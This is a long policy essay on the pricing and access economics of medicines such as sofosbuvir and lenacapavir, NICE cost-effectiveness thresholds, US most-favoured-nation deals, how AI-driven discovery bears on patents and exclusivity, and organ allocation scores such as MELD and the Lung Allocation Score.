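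The US Senate Finance Committee spent 18 months studying how Gilead set the price of Sovaldi, partly from the company's internal documents. Its 2015 report, *The Price of Sovaldi and Its Impact on the U.S. Health Care System*, found that Gilead had considered prices from $50,000 to $115,000. Gilead aimed to maximise revenue and to set a high starting point for the price of its next hepatitis C drug. It also foresaw that a high price would lead payers to restrict treatment.

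Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, restricted who could get treatment for hepatitis C. It covered about 700,000 people with the disease, and treating all of them at the list price would have cost almost $59 billion. In 2014 it spent $1.3 billion before rebates and treated fewer than 2.4% of them. Barua and colleagues (2015) found published criteria for 42 state programmes, of which 31 paid only for patients with advanced liver scarring or cirrhosis. Many also required patients to have stopped drinking or using drugs. Patients with milder disease had to wait until their livers got worse, and could infect others in the meantime.

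Federal officials warned the states in late 2015 that such limits might be illegal, and courts began to strike them down. Competition also helped by lowering prices. AbbVie launched a rival treatment in December 2014, and Gilead said that its average discount would reach 46% the next year. In 2017 AbbVie priced a newer cure at $26,400. Gilead's patents could not block AbbVie's treatments because they used different molecules.

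Egypt had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C, largely because public health campaigns had reused needles. In 2014 Gilead agreed to sell the Egyptian government its hepatitis C drug for $900 a course, about 1% of the American price. Egyptian companies then made their own versions, and by 2018 a course of combination treatment cost less than $100. Over seven months in 2018 and 2019, the government tested almost 50 million people for the virus and offered free treatment to those who had it.

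Louisiana found a way to treat many more people without a generic competitor. In 2019 it agreed to pay a Gilead subsidiary at most about $58 million a year for five years, in return for as much of a sofosbuvir combination as its Medicaid programme and prisons could use. Every extra patient adds to the bill under an ordinary contract, so a state saves money by treating fewer. Louisiana's subscription removed that incentive once spending reached the cap, because the state could then treat more patients without paying more for the drug. If the state had spent the full $290 million and met its original goal of treating 31,000 people, each course would have cost about $9,400. The company got a predictable income from patients whom the state would otherwise not have treated.

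Auty and colleagues (2022) compared Louisiana's Medicaid prescriptions with those of states without a subscription deal, and found that the subscription was associated with a more than fivefold rise. A similar deal in Washington state brought no clear increase. Washington had already lifted its limits on who could be treated, whereas Louisiana loosened its limits at about the time its subscription began. The subscription alone may therefore not explain Louisiana's result, though it let the state afford to stop turning patients away.

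### Lenacapavir: $28,000 or $40 a year

Lenacapavir, another Gilead drug, is a twice-yearly injection that is nearly 100% effective at preventing HIV infection. Gilead launched it for prevention in the United States in June 2025 at a list price of $28,218 a year. A generic version should cost $40 a year in 120 low- and middle-income countries, according to ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026). The American price is about 700 times as high. Generic companies expect to make the drug for $40 or less, not counting any help from donors.

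Eight months before its HIV prevention injection was first approved, Gilead licensed six generic manufacturers to make it without paying royalties, this time without waiting for a lawsuit. The FDA cleared the first generic 16 months after Gilead's original, as allAfrica's *Generic HIV Prevention Injection Moves Closer to 120 Countries After FDA Approval* (2026) reports. Gilead's patent still keeps that generic off the American market.

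Even so, few people were getting the generic at the end of 2026. The first delivery reached Zambia on 25 November, a year after Gilead's own product. The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) promised Uganda a delivery within days and Zimbabwe one in early 2027. The Indian company Hetero plans a first supply of 300,000 vials for the three countries, according to XOL Africa's *Hetero begins African rollout of generic HIV prevention drug lenacapavir* (2026). Each six-monthly dose takes two vials, so that is enough to protect 75,000 people for a year. Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) describes demand as far above what Gilead could supply. (Unitaid, a global health agency, helped to arrange one of the generic deals.)

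Many middle-income countries are outside the agreement. Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Peru hosted trials of the lenacapavir injection, but Gilead's licensees may not supply them. According to 't Hoen, the licences bar sales to many excluded countries even if their governments issue a compulsory licence, a restriction that a licence through the Medicines Patent Pool would not have contained. Brazil could import a generic when it overrode the efavirenz patent in 2007, but for lenacapavir it would have to find or build a manufacturer that Gilead had not licensed.

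### How a public payer sets a limit

Countries that pay full price also have to decide how much a medicine is worth. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund. NICE divides a medicine's extra cost by the extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it brings, both measured against current treatment.

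Suppose current treatment costs £5,000 per patient and brings 3 QALYs, while a new medicine costs £73,000 and brings 5. Then

(£73,000 − £5,000) ÷ (5 − 3) = £34,000 per QALY

NICE long used a range of £20,000 to £30,000. It normally recommended medicines below the range and refused those above it. Within the range, its committees also weighed factors such as the uncertainty of the evidence and how innovative the drug was, as DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains. In April 2026, NICE raised the range to £25,000–£35,000, the first formal increase since it was founded in 1999 (NICE, 2026).

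Under the old range, NICE would have refused the medicine at £34,000 per QALY unless the company cut the price by at least £8,000. Under the new range, a committee may accept it without a price cut. The most the NHS would pay for the two extra QALYs, on top of the cost of current treatment, rises from £60,000 to £70,000. A higher threshold lets NICE recommend more medicines, but also lets companies charge more for medicines it would have recommended anyway. NICE already recommended 91% of the roughly 70 medicines it evaluated each year, and expects the change to add three to five.

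When the NHS pays for a drug, it has less money for other care. Claxton and colleagues (2015) estimated that the NHS gains one QALY for about every £13,000 it spends on other care. If they are right, paying £68,000 for two QALYs means other patients lose about five. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify those patients.

A threshold also affects how companies set prices. Suppose the manufacturer in the invented example could make all 400 courses, treatment had no other costs and NICE would pay up to £35,000 per QALY. One course adds an average of 1.5 QALYs in group A, 10 in B, 10.5 in C and 4.5 in D.

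| Price per course | Groups NICE would fund | Revenue | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| £367,500 | C | £36.75 million | 15 |
| £350,000 | B and C | £70 million | 65 |
| £157,500 | B, C and D | £47.25 million | 95 |
| £52,500 | All four | £21 million | 125 |

If the company must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most at £350,000. NICE would then refuse the medicine to groups A and D, and 60 people it could have saved would die, even though NICE had applied its rule correctly and every course it bought counted as good value. Charging each group a different price would avoid these deaths, but the company would then collect the full value of every QALY, and the NHS would pay £92.75 million.

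NICE accepts about 10% more than its usual cost per QALY for some cures, and £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for ultra-rare diseases, because companies have few patients from whom to recover their costs. A medicine that meets NICE's limit may still cost too much in total. NICE recommended sofosbuvir treatments, but so many patients qualified at once that NHS England limited the number treated to about 10,000 in 2016–17.

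### The American price agreements

NICE's new threshold was part of a trade deal with the United States, under which the NHS could spend 25% more on new medicines, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. Americans pay three to four times as much as people in other countries for the same drugs. President Trump's government has tried to narrow this gap with "most-favoured-nation" agreements, in which companies promise to charge Americans the same prices as in other rich countries.

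In July 2025 the Trump administration sent its demands to 17 drug companies. According to a critical report from the Senate Finance Committee, the demands included prices in line with those abroad for Medicaid and for newly launched drugs. Pfizer was the first to sign a deal, in September 2025, and 26 companies had signed by 31 August 2026. Semuels (2026) reports in *What Trump's Most-Favored-Nation Deal Means for Drug Prices* that the companies got relief from tariffs on medicines in return.

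The agreements mainly cover Medicaid, whose patients already pay little for their drugs, so most of the savings go to governments. A company pays a participating state an extra rebate whenever Medicaid's net price exceeds the price abroad. Hwang and colleagues estimated in July 2026, using a model rather than measured savings, that this could save $8.6 billion a year, about 35% of net spending on the drugs they studied, according to Becker's *Most-favored-nation pricing could save Medicaid $8.6B* (2026). CRFB's *Medicaid Could Save from Most-Favored-Nation Drug Pricing, but the Amount is Uncertain* (2026) adds that Medicaid already receives the best price of any American payer, so it has less to save than Medicare, the programme for older people.

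The government's Council of Economic Advisers is more hopeful. In *Savings from Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Drug Pricing Policy* (2026), it expects most makers of brand-name drugs without competitors to sign. HMP Global Learning Network (2026) reports that the Council estimates savings of $529 billion over ten years. Medicaid savings of $8.6 billion a year would come to $86 billion over that time, so most of the total would have to come from other buyers or from companies outside Hwang's study.

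There is little evidence yet that patients pay less. On 18 September the White House extended its promise of lower prices to all 50 state Medicaid programmes (*President Donald J. Trump Announces Lower Drug Prices*, 2026). A day later NPR reported that it was still unclear which drugs would be affected (*A year ago, President Trump pledged to lower Medicaid drug prices*, 2026). Prescription drug prices fell in 2026, but experts told Cuno-Booth (*Trump Claims Credit for Drug Price Decline*, 2026) that other causes probably explain most of the fall. The government has not published the full terms of the agreements, though the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) obtained copies of those with Pfizer and Eli Lilly under freedom of information law.

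The agreements could also make medicines scarcer abroad. Suppose a company sells a drug to 10,000 Americans at $50,000 each and to 10,000 people in a second country at $5,000 each, earning $550 million. If it must give Americans the lower price, it earns only $100 million, but it can still earn $500 million by leaving the second country. Luca Maini, a health economist at Harvard, found that similar rules in Europe led companies to delay launches in lower-income countries. The American agreements compare prices with those of other wealthy countries, so the poorest countries probably won't be affected, but the less wealthy countries on the list face more risk. Hwang thinks the long-term savings are "likely illusory", because companies can raise their foreign prices instead.

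### Do high prices pay for research?

Drug companies argue that high prices on successful drugs pay for the many that fail, and that investors will not fund new cures if governments cut the reward for existing ones. Gilead paid about $11 billion for Pharmasset, which discovered sofosbuvir, before anyone knew whether regulators would approve the drug. A cure can also avoid the later cost of treating liver failure.

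Drug research responds to expected revenue. Dubois and colleagues (2015) compared the number of new drugs for different diseases with the size of their markets, and estimated that about $2.5 billion in additional revenue leads to one more new drug. Gilead's hepatitis C drugs earned $20.6 billion in the United States in their first 21 months, after rebates. By that estimate, halving their prices from the start, without increasing the number of patients treated, would have led to about four fewer new drugs.

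That is a real loss, and anyone who favours lower prices has to count it. But the estimate is an average across many diseases, and four average new drugs may do much less good than a cure for hepatitis C. 't Hoen and colleagues cite a review of 3,096 products approved in France from 1981 to 2004, which found that 68% offered nothing new. The effect of moderate price cuts also looks small at first. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, estimated in 2021 what would happen if expected returns on the most lucrative fifth of drugs fell by 15% to 25%. It projected 0.5% fewer new drugs in the first decade and 8% fewer in the third. (AI could change these figures by making research cheaper.)

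The industry's argument is weakest for poor countries. Of 1,556 new drugs marketed worldwide between 1975 and 2004, only 20 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which account for 12% of the world's disease burden. Companies did little research for patients who could not pay, and charging those patients more would not have raised enough money to change that. A World Health Organization commission concluded in 2006 that stronger patents in developing countries would not significantly increase research into the diseases found mainly there. The argument therefore supports charging high prices in rich countries and low prices in poor ones, as with lenacapavir in the United States and Zambia. That arrangement would end if rich countries insisted on paying the same price as poor ones.

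### Which shortages were physical?

The hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir was scarce almost entirely because of its price. Egypt was treating people for less than $100 while some American states still made patients wait for treatment until their livers had deteriorated.

High prices were also the main cause of the shortage of HIV treatment around 2000, although Indian factories would have needed time to supply millions of people. Once generics were cheap, donors' budgets and the number of clinics and nurses limited how many people could be treated. Lower prices made it possible to treat many more people, but reaching 5 million still took a decade.

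Lenacapavir is scarce for different reasons in different places. In the United States, the obstacle is the price. In Zambia and Uganda in 2026, it is mainly limited supply, because agencies want more doses than manufacturers can yet deliver. Exclusivity contributed to this shortage, since Gilead was the only supplier until the generics arrived. In the middle-income countries that the licences don't cover, patients may go without the drug even after production meets demand.

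If an AI-discovered pill such as rentosertib works, it would probably become scarce because of its price rather than limited production, as sofosbuvir did, since chemists can make it in bulk. Choosing patients by urgency or by lottery would then only determine who goes without, while a licence, a subscription or a lower price could end the shortage. Those measures would not quickly increase the supply of a made-to-order treatment such as CAR-T therapy.

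## Does cheaper discovery weaken the case for patents and high prices?

Governments grant exclusivity, and accept the high prices that come with it, so that companies can recover their research costs before competitors sell cheap copies. If AI makes research cheaper or less likely to fail, a shorter period of exclusivity or a lower price should be enough to recover those costs.

Durvasula and Ouellette, in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, put the argument as a formula. A company will develop a drug only if

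t ≥ c ÷ (p × π)

Here t is the number of years of exclusivity, c is the cost of bringing the drug to market, p is its chance of success and π is the yearly profit until generic copies arrive. One of their hypothetical drugs costs $600 million, has a 10% chance of success and would earn $500 million a year. It needs 12 years of exclusivity, about what the average American pill gets in practice. Another costs $300 million, has the same chance of success and would earn $800 million a year, so it needs only 3.75 years. Exclusivity beyond the minimum keeps some patients from a drug that the company would have developed anyway.

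Clinical trials make up about 70% of research costs, according to the industry's preferred estimates, which Syed cites in *Does Pharma Need Patents?* If the same split applies to the $600 million drug and AI halves the cost of discovery, the drug needs 10.2 years of exclusivity instead of 12. If discovery were free, it would still need 8.4 years.

Higher success rates in trials could save more, but the amount depends on the phase. At the average costs per phase that Santoro gives, raising the share of drugs that pass Phase 1 from 50% to 85% would cut trial spending per approved drug by only 11%, because more drugs would go on to fail in the more expensive Phase 2. The same proportional improvement in Phase 2, from 40% to 68%, would cut it by 30%, but so far AI has a promising record only in Phase 1.

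AI could also reduce the profit that pays for drug development. *AI and Drug Patents* (Quinn, 2026) describes "super-fast followers", competitors that quickly analyse a published invention and pursue related molecules. If one of them halved the annual profit from the $600 million drug after four years, the drug would take 20 years to pay for itself instead of 12. Patients would benefit from the competition, but fewer companies might risk developing the first drug.

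### Who keeps the savings?

For decades, drug companies have told governments that patents must become stronger because research keeps getting riskier and more expensive. Christopher Garrison, a legal adviser on intellectual property, points out in Medicines Law & Policy's *Pharmaceutical patents and data exclusivity in an age of AI-driven drug discovery* that, by the same argument, protection should become weaker if AI makes research less risky and expensive. If governments leave the rules alone, he adds, companies' profits could rise sharply, or new medicines could become unpatentable, either because no human invented them or because AI had made them obvious.

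Without new rules, cheaper discovery is more likely to raise profits than to lower prices. A company with exclusivity charges what buyers will pay, regardless of what it has already spent on research. Gilead priced sofosbuvir this way.

Faster work before trials can even lengthen a drug's exclusivity. A patent lasts 20 years from the date the company applies for it. Durvasula and Ouellette say companies apply, on average, 26 months before trials begin. If AI cut those 26 months to 12, a successful drug could have 14 more months on the market before its patent expired. For a drug that earns $500 million a year, those extra months would be worth more than $580 million.

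Higher profits would also attract more research, so patients would benefit from AI through more medicines rather than lower prices. That would help people whose disease has no treatment yet, but do little for those who cannot afford an existing one.

### Can an AI-discovered medicine be patented?

In most countries, only a human can legally be an inventor. Stephen Thaler challenged this rule by applying for patents on a flashlight and a container lid, naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* recounts how patent offices in the United States and elsewhere refused the applications. An Australian court sided with him in 2021, but its decision was overturned the next year.

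People can still patent what they invent with AI's help. In its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the US Patent and Trademark Office tells its examiners to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person must have conceived the invention, which means having a specific solution in mind, not just a goal or a research plan.

It is unclear whether rentosertib, Insilico's drug for lung fibrosis, passes this test. Its two American patents name only people as inventors, but the law firm Steptoe notes that Insilico's scientists credit software with much of the work. One AI system ranked TNIK, the protein the drug targets, first among the candidates, and another ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose molecules. People chose where on the protein the molecule should bind, narrowed the search and decided which molecules to make and test.

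A competitor could argue that the software conceived the molecule. The owner of a patent can usually correct a mistaken list of inventors, but here there would be no human to add. In April 2026 a federal appeals court held that a patent is invalid if it names the wrong inventors and the owner cannot correct the error. No court has decided how much of a molecule a person must have conceived.

Goldstein and Holman (2026) say the patent office's view that AI is merely a tool is a legal fiction. They propose that Congress let whoever owns an invention apply for the patent without naming an inventor, according to Sterne Kessler's summary.

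This would not solve the problem of obviousness. A patent requires an inventive step, meaning the invention would not have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Managing IP's *Life sciences firms reveal how AI could disrupt patent strategies* cites a head of intellectual property in oncology, who says that patent offices may raise the standard as drug companies use AI more, because the "person" of ordinary skill might not be human. A molecule that anyone with the usual software could have found would be obvious regardless of who is named on the application.

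A medicine without a patent would still have some protection. Under a separate rule called regulatory exclusivity, the FDA refuses for some years to approve copies that rely on the original company's trial data. The period is five years for a new small molecule, seven for a rare-disease drug and twelve for a biologic, a medicine made in living cells. Five years would be enough for the $300 million drug above but not for the $600 million one. Without patents, cheap copies of some medicines would therefore arrive years earlier, but other medicines would not be developed.

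So far, AI companies do get patents. Freilich and Rai (2026), in *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs*, conclude that these patents show scientific progress but raise new legal challenges. Their earlier study, published in *Science*, compared 77 patents from AI drug companies with similar patents from other companies. IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) reports the results:

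| | AI companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Patents with any tests in living animals | 23% | 47% |
| Compounds tested in animals, average per patent | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Patents with data on absorption, toxicity and similar properties | 12% | 26% |
| Patents that disclose a specific formulation | 1% | 14% |

Freilich and Rai worry that AI companies patent molecules they have barely tested. If a company fails to develop a molecule, its patent may discourage others from trying, and patients might never get the medicine. They suggest a higher standard for granting patents.

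IPKat, a blog on patent law, replies that patent law does not require animal tests, and that more than half of the other companies' patents had none either. Small companies have always applied early to attract investors, and a partner will look at much more than the patent before buying a licence. These are good reasons not to treat the missing data as proof of reckless patenting. The study also could not establish how many of the "other" companies had used AI. Comparing how often the 77 patents and the others lead to trials would settle the argument.

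### Should exclusivity get shorter as AI cuts costs?

Villarreal (2026), in *AI in Pharmaceutical Research and Development*, proposes that Congress create tiers of regulatory exclusivity based on measurable efficiency gains from AI. The more AI reduced the burden of research, the sooner generic companies could enter the market. *AI (Re)Defining Pharmaceutical Exclusivities* (2022) also called for shorter exclusivity periods, especially for biologics, arguing that AI and other technologies had made trials faster and cheaper.

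Such tiers could easily discourage the savings they depend on. Suppose AI saves $100 million on the $600 million drug, so that the drug needs 10 years of exclusivity instead of 12. If Congress takes away those two years, the company's expected profit falls by 10% of $1 billion, which is also $100 million. The company then gains nothing from using AI if it discloses that use. It could probably hide much of it, since even patent applications do not have to explain how a company found a molecule.

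Congress could instead base the tiers on average savings across the industry. Each company would then keep whatever it saved beyond the average, and officials would not have to decide which medicines count as AI-discovered. But some drugs that are unusually expensive to test would no longer be worth developing. Durvasula and Ouellette considered setting a separate period for each drug, but concluded that a government with enough information to get each period right might as well pay for the drug directly.

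Villarreal's tiers would also do little for many pills, because their patents outlast their regulatory exclusivity. If a pill has five years of regulatory exclusivity but valid patents block generics for twelve, cutting the exclusivity to three years would not bring generics to market sooner. Congress cannot simply shorten the patents, because TRIPS does not allow it.

Durvasula and Ouellette therefore suggest a voluntary exchange. A company would get a fixed period of regulatory exclusivity, perhaps 12 years, and give up the right to use its patents against generics afterwards. Both sides would save on lawsuits and know when competition would start, which they often don't know at present. Esbriet, an older pill for pulmonary fibrosis, had 20 patents that should have kept generics away for almost 19 years, but the first generic arrived after eight.

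Syed would phase out drug patents. He argues that a new medicine consists of two separate pieces of knowledge, the compound and the trial data showing that it is safe and works in people. Searching for compounds is risky, but each attempt is cheap, so many teams can search at once without patents. Trials are much more expensive, and copying the results costs almost nothing once regulators let generic companies rely on them. He therefore thinks exclusivity should protect the data. Patents do this only indirectly, because companies must apply for them before anyone knows how well the drug works.

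AI makes this argument stronger. As compounds get cheaper to find, trials make up more of a new medicine's cost, and they still have to be paid for. Protecting the data would also encourage companies to test molecules that software has already published, which nobody can patent as new. However, patents also deter rivals before trials begin, so that two companies do not each spend hundreds of millions of dollars testing the same molecule. Ordinary regulatory exclusivity starts only at approval, so any replacement for patents would need a way to reserve a molecule earlier.

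### Buyouts, advance commitments and prizes

Under all these reforms, high prices still pay for research, though for less time. Governments could also pay developers directly and let patients buy the medicine for about what it costs to make.

In a patent buyout, the government buys the patent and lets anyone make the drug. Suppose a course costs $1,000 to make and sells for $50,000. Each year 10,000 patients need it, but insurers and public payers cover only 4,000. The company earns $196 million a year, or $1.96 billion over its ten remaining years of exclusivity. If the government pays the company $1.96 billion and generic companies sell the drug at cost, all 10,000 patients can have it. Spread over ten years, the buyout and production cost $206 million a year, compared with the $200 million payers already spend. Leaving interest aside, 6,000 more patients are treated each year for an extra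 $6 million a year.

The government would struggle to set the right price for a patent because the company knows more about the drug and has an incentive to exaggerate its value. The economist Michael Kremer suggested an auction in which rival companies bid for the patent. The government would usually pay the owner a price based on the bids and then let anyone make the drug. In a few cases, chosen at random, the highest bidder would have to buy the patent, so careless bids would be risky.

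A buyout comes after the invention, whereas in an advance market commitment, sponsors promise to buy a certain amount of a medicine that doesn't exist yet, at a set price, if it meets their requirements. Suppose developing a drug costs $200 million and has a 20% chance of success. The company then needs $1 billion in profit if it succeeds. Sponsors could promise $520 a course for the first 2 million courses, which cost $20 each to make, if the company agrees to sell all later courses for $25. If the drug fails, the sponsors pay nothing.

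If AI doubled the chance of success to 40%, a promise of $270 a course would be enough, and the sponsors would save $500 million. But they have to set the price years ahead. While AI is changing the odds quickly, they are likely to promise too much, or to expect too much from AI, promise too little and get no medicine. An advance commitment does have an advantage in a physical shortage, because the company is paid only for delivering courses and so has a reason to build the factory early.

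A prize per QALY pays a company according to the health its medicine brings. In the invented example with enough courses for all 400 patients, a company facing NICE's limit earned the most, £70 million, by setting a price that shut out groups A and D. Treating all four groups adds 2,650 QALYs. If the government offered about £26,400 per QALY and the company supplied the medicine at cost, the company would earn the same £70 million, but only if all four groups were treated. Leaving out group A would reduce its earnings by about £4 million.

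Someone has to measure the QALYs, however, and the company will want a high count. Congress has barred some uses of QALYs because they give less weight to extending the life of a disabled person. Durvasula and Ouellette instead use a measure that counts every added year of life equally. They also point out that bills to replace drug patents with prizes have made no progress in Congress. Garrison mentions another option, basing payment on how much a company invested. Investment is easier to audit than health gains, but paying for it rewards spending whether or not patients benefit.

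One proposal from 2025 would fund prizes out of the extra tax revenue that AI might bring in. The American government would set aside 1% of any revenue far above the normal trend until 2040, and a panel of AI models would divide the money among those responsible for medical advances, in proportion to the QALYs those advances added. Suppose revenue reached $16.5 trillion in 2032, when $6.2 trillion would have been normal, and the government counted $6 trillion of it as a windfall. The prize fund that year would be $60 billion. It would pay $20,000 per QALY if the advances had added 3 million QALYs, and $10,000 if they had added 6 million.

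A government can easily make this promise because it pays nothing if the windfall never comes. But because the windfall may never come, the promise is a poor way to finance a trial that has to start next year. Using AI models as judges would also be awkward if their makers had a stake in the winning drugs.

### Would royalties for AI companies raise prices?

AI companies may well want such a stake. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company might cover a drug developer's AI costs and "get some royalty" on what it discovered. OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had suggested the same idea.

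Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, objects that trials, not discovery, are the bottleneck. He compares OpenAI's offer to giving Stephen King free Microsoft Word in return for a share of his next book. The numbers support him. A 5% royalty on the profit from the $600 million drug would cost its developer $30 million on average, even allowing for the 90% chance of failure, while Insilico reportedly took one project from target to candidate for $2.6 million in total. Developers can also pay for a model from OpenAI or a competitor instead of giving up a royalty.

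Royalties make more sense when the AI company contributes more than software. WIPO's *Commercialization pathways* describes an agreement under which BenevolentAI finds new drug targets for AstraZeneca in return for research funding, milestone payments and royalties. Altman presented OpenAI as a possible investor in research that needs a lot of capital. If OpenAI paid for trials, it would share the largest cost and risk, and a royalty would be an ordinary return on that investment.

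Whether patients pay for the royalty depends on how the contract defines it. If the AI company takes 5% of profit, the developer's most profitable price stays the same, because the price that maximizes total profit also maximizes the 95% the developer keeps. A 5% royalty on sales raises that price, because the developer gives up part of its revenue but still pays the whole cost of production.

Suppose 10,000 patients would get a medicine if it were free, and one fewer gets it for every $10 added to the price. If a course costs $1,000 to make, the most profitable price is $50,500, and a 5% royalty on sales raises it by only $26. If a course costs $40,000 to make, as a cell therapy might, the royalty raises the most profitable price from $70,000 to about $71,050, and 105 patients lose access. If a payer such as NICE sets a firm price limit and the company already charges it, the royalty cannot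 raise the price.

Generic companies have much less profit to share. If competition has brought a medicine's price down to its production cost of $40 a year, a 5% royalty on sales raises the price to about $42, and patients or donors pay the whole increase. Contracts could exempt sales in poor countries, and WIPO lists royalty-free humanitarian use as a term that licences may include.

Even a royalty that doesn't change a drug's price can keep the drug from reaching patients. If the royalty takes 5% of the profit, the $600 million drug needs 12.6 years of exclusivity instead of 12. If it gets only 12, the developer will drop it unless the AI company's help is worth at least $30 million.

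## Should the sickest come first, or those who would benefit most?

Better incentives may bring more medicine in later years, but they don't help patients who need a course before a factory can make it. Doctors then have to choose among those patients, and transplant services have decades of records of such choices. Lungs can't be manufactured to make up for a shortage of donors. In 2024, 3,710 Americans joined the waiting list for a lung and surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*.

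Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, distinguishes three rules that people often confuse: serve those who are worst off now, those who will be best off afterwards, or those whom the treatment improves most. In the invented example, group A is worst off now, with a 90% risk of death. Group C will be best off afterwards, with a 5% risk, though most of its members would have lived anyway. Group B improves most if officials count survival, and group C improves most if they count years of life.

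### Livers: a score for urgency

In the 1990s, an American patient's place in the queue for a liver depended partly on how long they had waited and on whether they were in intensive care, on an ordinary ward or at home. In 2002 the national transplant network switched to the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which estimates from three blood tests how likely a patient is to die within about three months:

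MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, bilirubin rises as the liver stops clearing waste, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Results below 1 count as 1. Scores run from 6 to 40, and the patient with the highest score goes first.

A patient with a creatinine of 2.0, a bilirubin of 5.0 and an INR of 1.8 gets 6.6, 6.1 and 6.6 points for the three tests. Adding the formula's constant brings the total to 25.7, which rounds to 26. The formula does not account for how long the patient would live with a new liver.

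The formula also had a fault that took two decades to correct. Women usually have less muscle than men and so make less creatinine, even when their kidneys work equally badly. If the patient above were a woman whose creatinine was 1.5 because she had less muscle, she would score 23. The current version, MELD 3.0, dates from 2023. It adds two blood tests and gives women 1.33 extra points, changes that its developers expected to prevent at least 20 deaths a year on the waiting list, according to Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*.

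Fewer patients died waiting after MELD was introduced, at least at first. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* describes a steady decline in the United States and gives figures for Europe, where waiting-list mortality at one centre fell from 18% in the year before MELD to 10% in the year after. Across Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs, it fell from 20% in 2002–2005 to 10% in 2007. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in care may explain some of the fall.

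Germany's later experience was much worse. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* reports that at Berlin's Charité hospital the average MELD score at transplant rose from 15.8 in 2005 to 20.1 in 2012. Five-year survival fell from 79.9% to 60.3% over the same period, and the national ratio of waiting-list deaths to active patients nearly doubled. MELD was not the only cause, since the hospital's transplants also fell from 139 a year to 68, and German surgeons were accepting livers that other countries might have turned down. But the figures fit an old worry about ranking patients by urgency, which is that when organs are very scarce, everyone waits until they are gravely ill, and by then a transplant works less well.

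A score can also leave out the condition that threatens a patient's life. People with liver cancer may have fairly good blood tests, so the network gives them extra "exception points". Dale and colleagues cite evidence that these patients did better after transplant than patients without exceptions, which suggests the network may have given them too many points.

In 2018 researchers built a machine-learning alternative to MELD that saved more lives in simulations. The transplant network adopted MELD 3.0 instead, partly because doctors could understand and check it.

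Ranking patients by urgency can change how doctors treat them if the ranking depends on treatment. Since 2018, a patient's rank for a heart transplant has depended largely on which devices are keeping them alive. Doctors responded by using more balloon pumps and other short-term devices, which carry a high rank, and fewer long-term pumps, which now carry a lower one. Waiting-list deaths fell, but estimated survival six months after transplant also fell, from 93.4% to 77.9%, according to Dale and colleagues. Older donors and longer journeys for the hearts may account for some of the drop in survival.

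### Lungs: urgency against survival

Before 2005, donor lungs in the United States went to whoever had waited longest, and nearly 30% of patients died before their turn, according to *Lung Transplantation in a New Era in the Field of Cystic Fibrosis*. Ranking patients by waiting time puts those with fast-moving diseases at a disadvantage. From 1995, the US organ network added 90 days to the waiting time of patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the disease that rentosertib is meant to treat, because so many of them died early.

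The Lung Allocation Score replaced the queue in 2005. It used two predictions for each patient: the number of days they would live during the next year without a transplant (W), and the number of days they would live during the first year after one (P).

Raw score = P − 2W

Final score = 100 × (raw score + 730) ÷ 1,095

The raw score is the gain from the transplant, P − W, minus W again, so urgency counts twice. The second line only converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100.

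Suppose one patient would live 50 days without a transplant and 200 with one, while another would live 120 days without one and 320 with one. The second patient would gain more, 200 days compared with 150. But the first patient gets the lungs because they have the higher score, 100 compared with 80 before conversion to the final scale and 76 compared with 74 after.

By 2007 the waiting list had shrunk by 54%, the median wait had dropped from almost three years to under 141 days, and waiting-list mortality was 31% lower than in 2004. However, one-year survival after transplant fell, and waiting-list mortality later slowly rose again.

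The 2005 score predicted survival without a transplant much better than survival after one. Dale and colleagues describe a test by Parker and colleagues on 11,539 candidates and 9,377 recipients. It used the c-statistic, which is roughly the chance that a model puts two patients in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The c-statistic was 0.85 for survival without a transplant and 0.58 for survival after one. The score therefore combined a good measure of urgency with something close to a guess about benefit.

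In March 2023 the network introduced a composite score with these weights:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival without a transplant | 25% |
| Expected survival after a transplant, over five years | 25% |
| Access: points for children and for people who once donated an organ | 25% |
| Biological disadvantages: blood type, antibodies and height | 15% |
| Distance and cost of moving the lungs | 10% |

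Urgency no longer counts double, and distance is now one consideration among several, whereas the old rules favoured anyone within 250 nautical miles of the donor. According to *Transplant Access, Waitlist Outcomes, and Survival Among Candidates With Lung-Liver Listing Intent*, early national analyses suggest that the composite score has widened access for some groups who did badly before, including people who need more than one organ. This is a gain for them, but because the supply of lungs is fixed, it leaves fewer for others, and it does not show that more patients survive.

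### How a British score came to disadvantage the young

The United Kingdom gave more weight to benefit. Its planners simulated allocating livers by need, by survival after transplant and by the difference a transplant makes. The last rule reduced waiting-list deaths and produced the most years of life, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. Since March 2018 the health service has allocated about half of deceased donors' livers by Transplant Benefit Score, offering each to the patient with the highest score. It calculates the score from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

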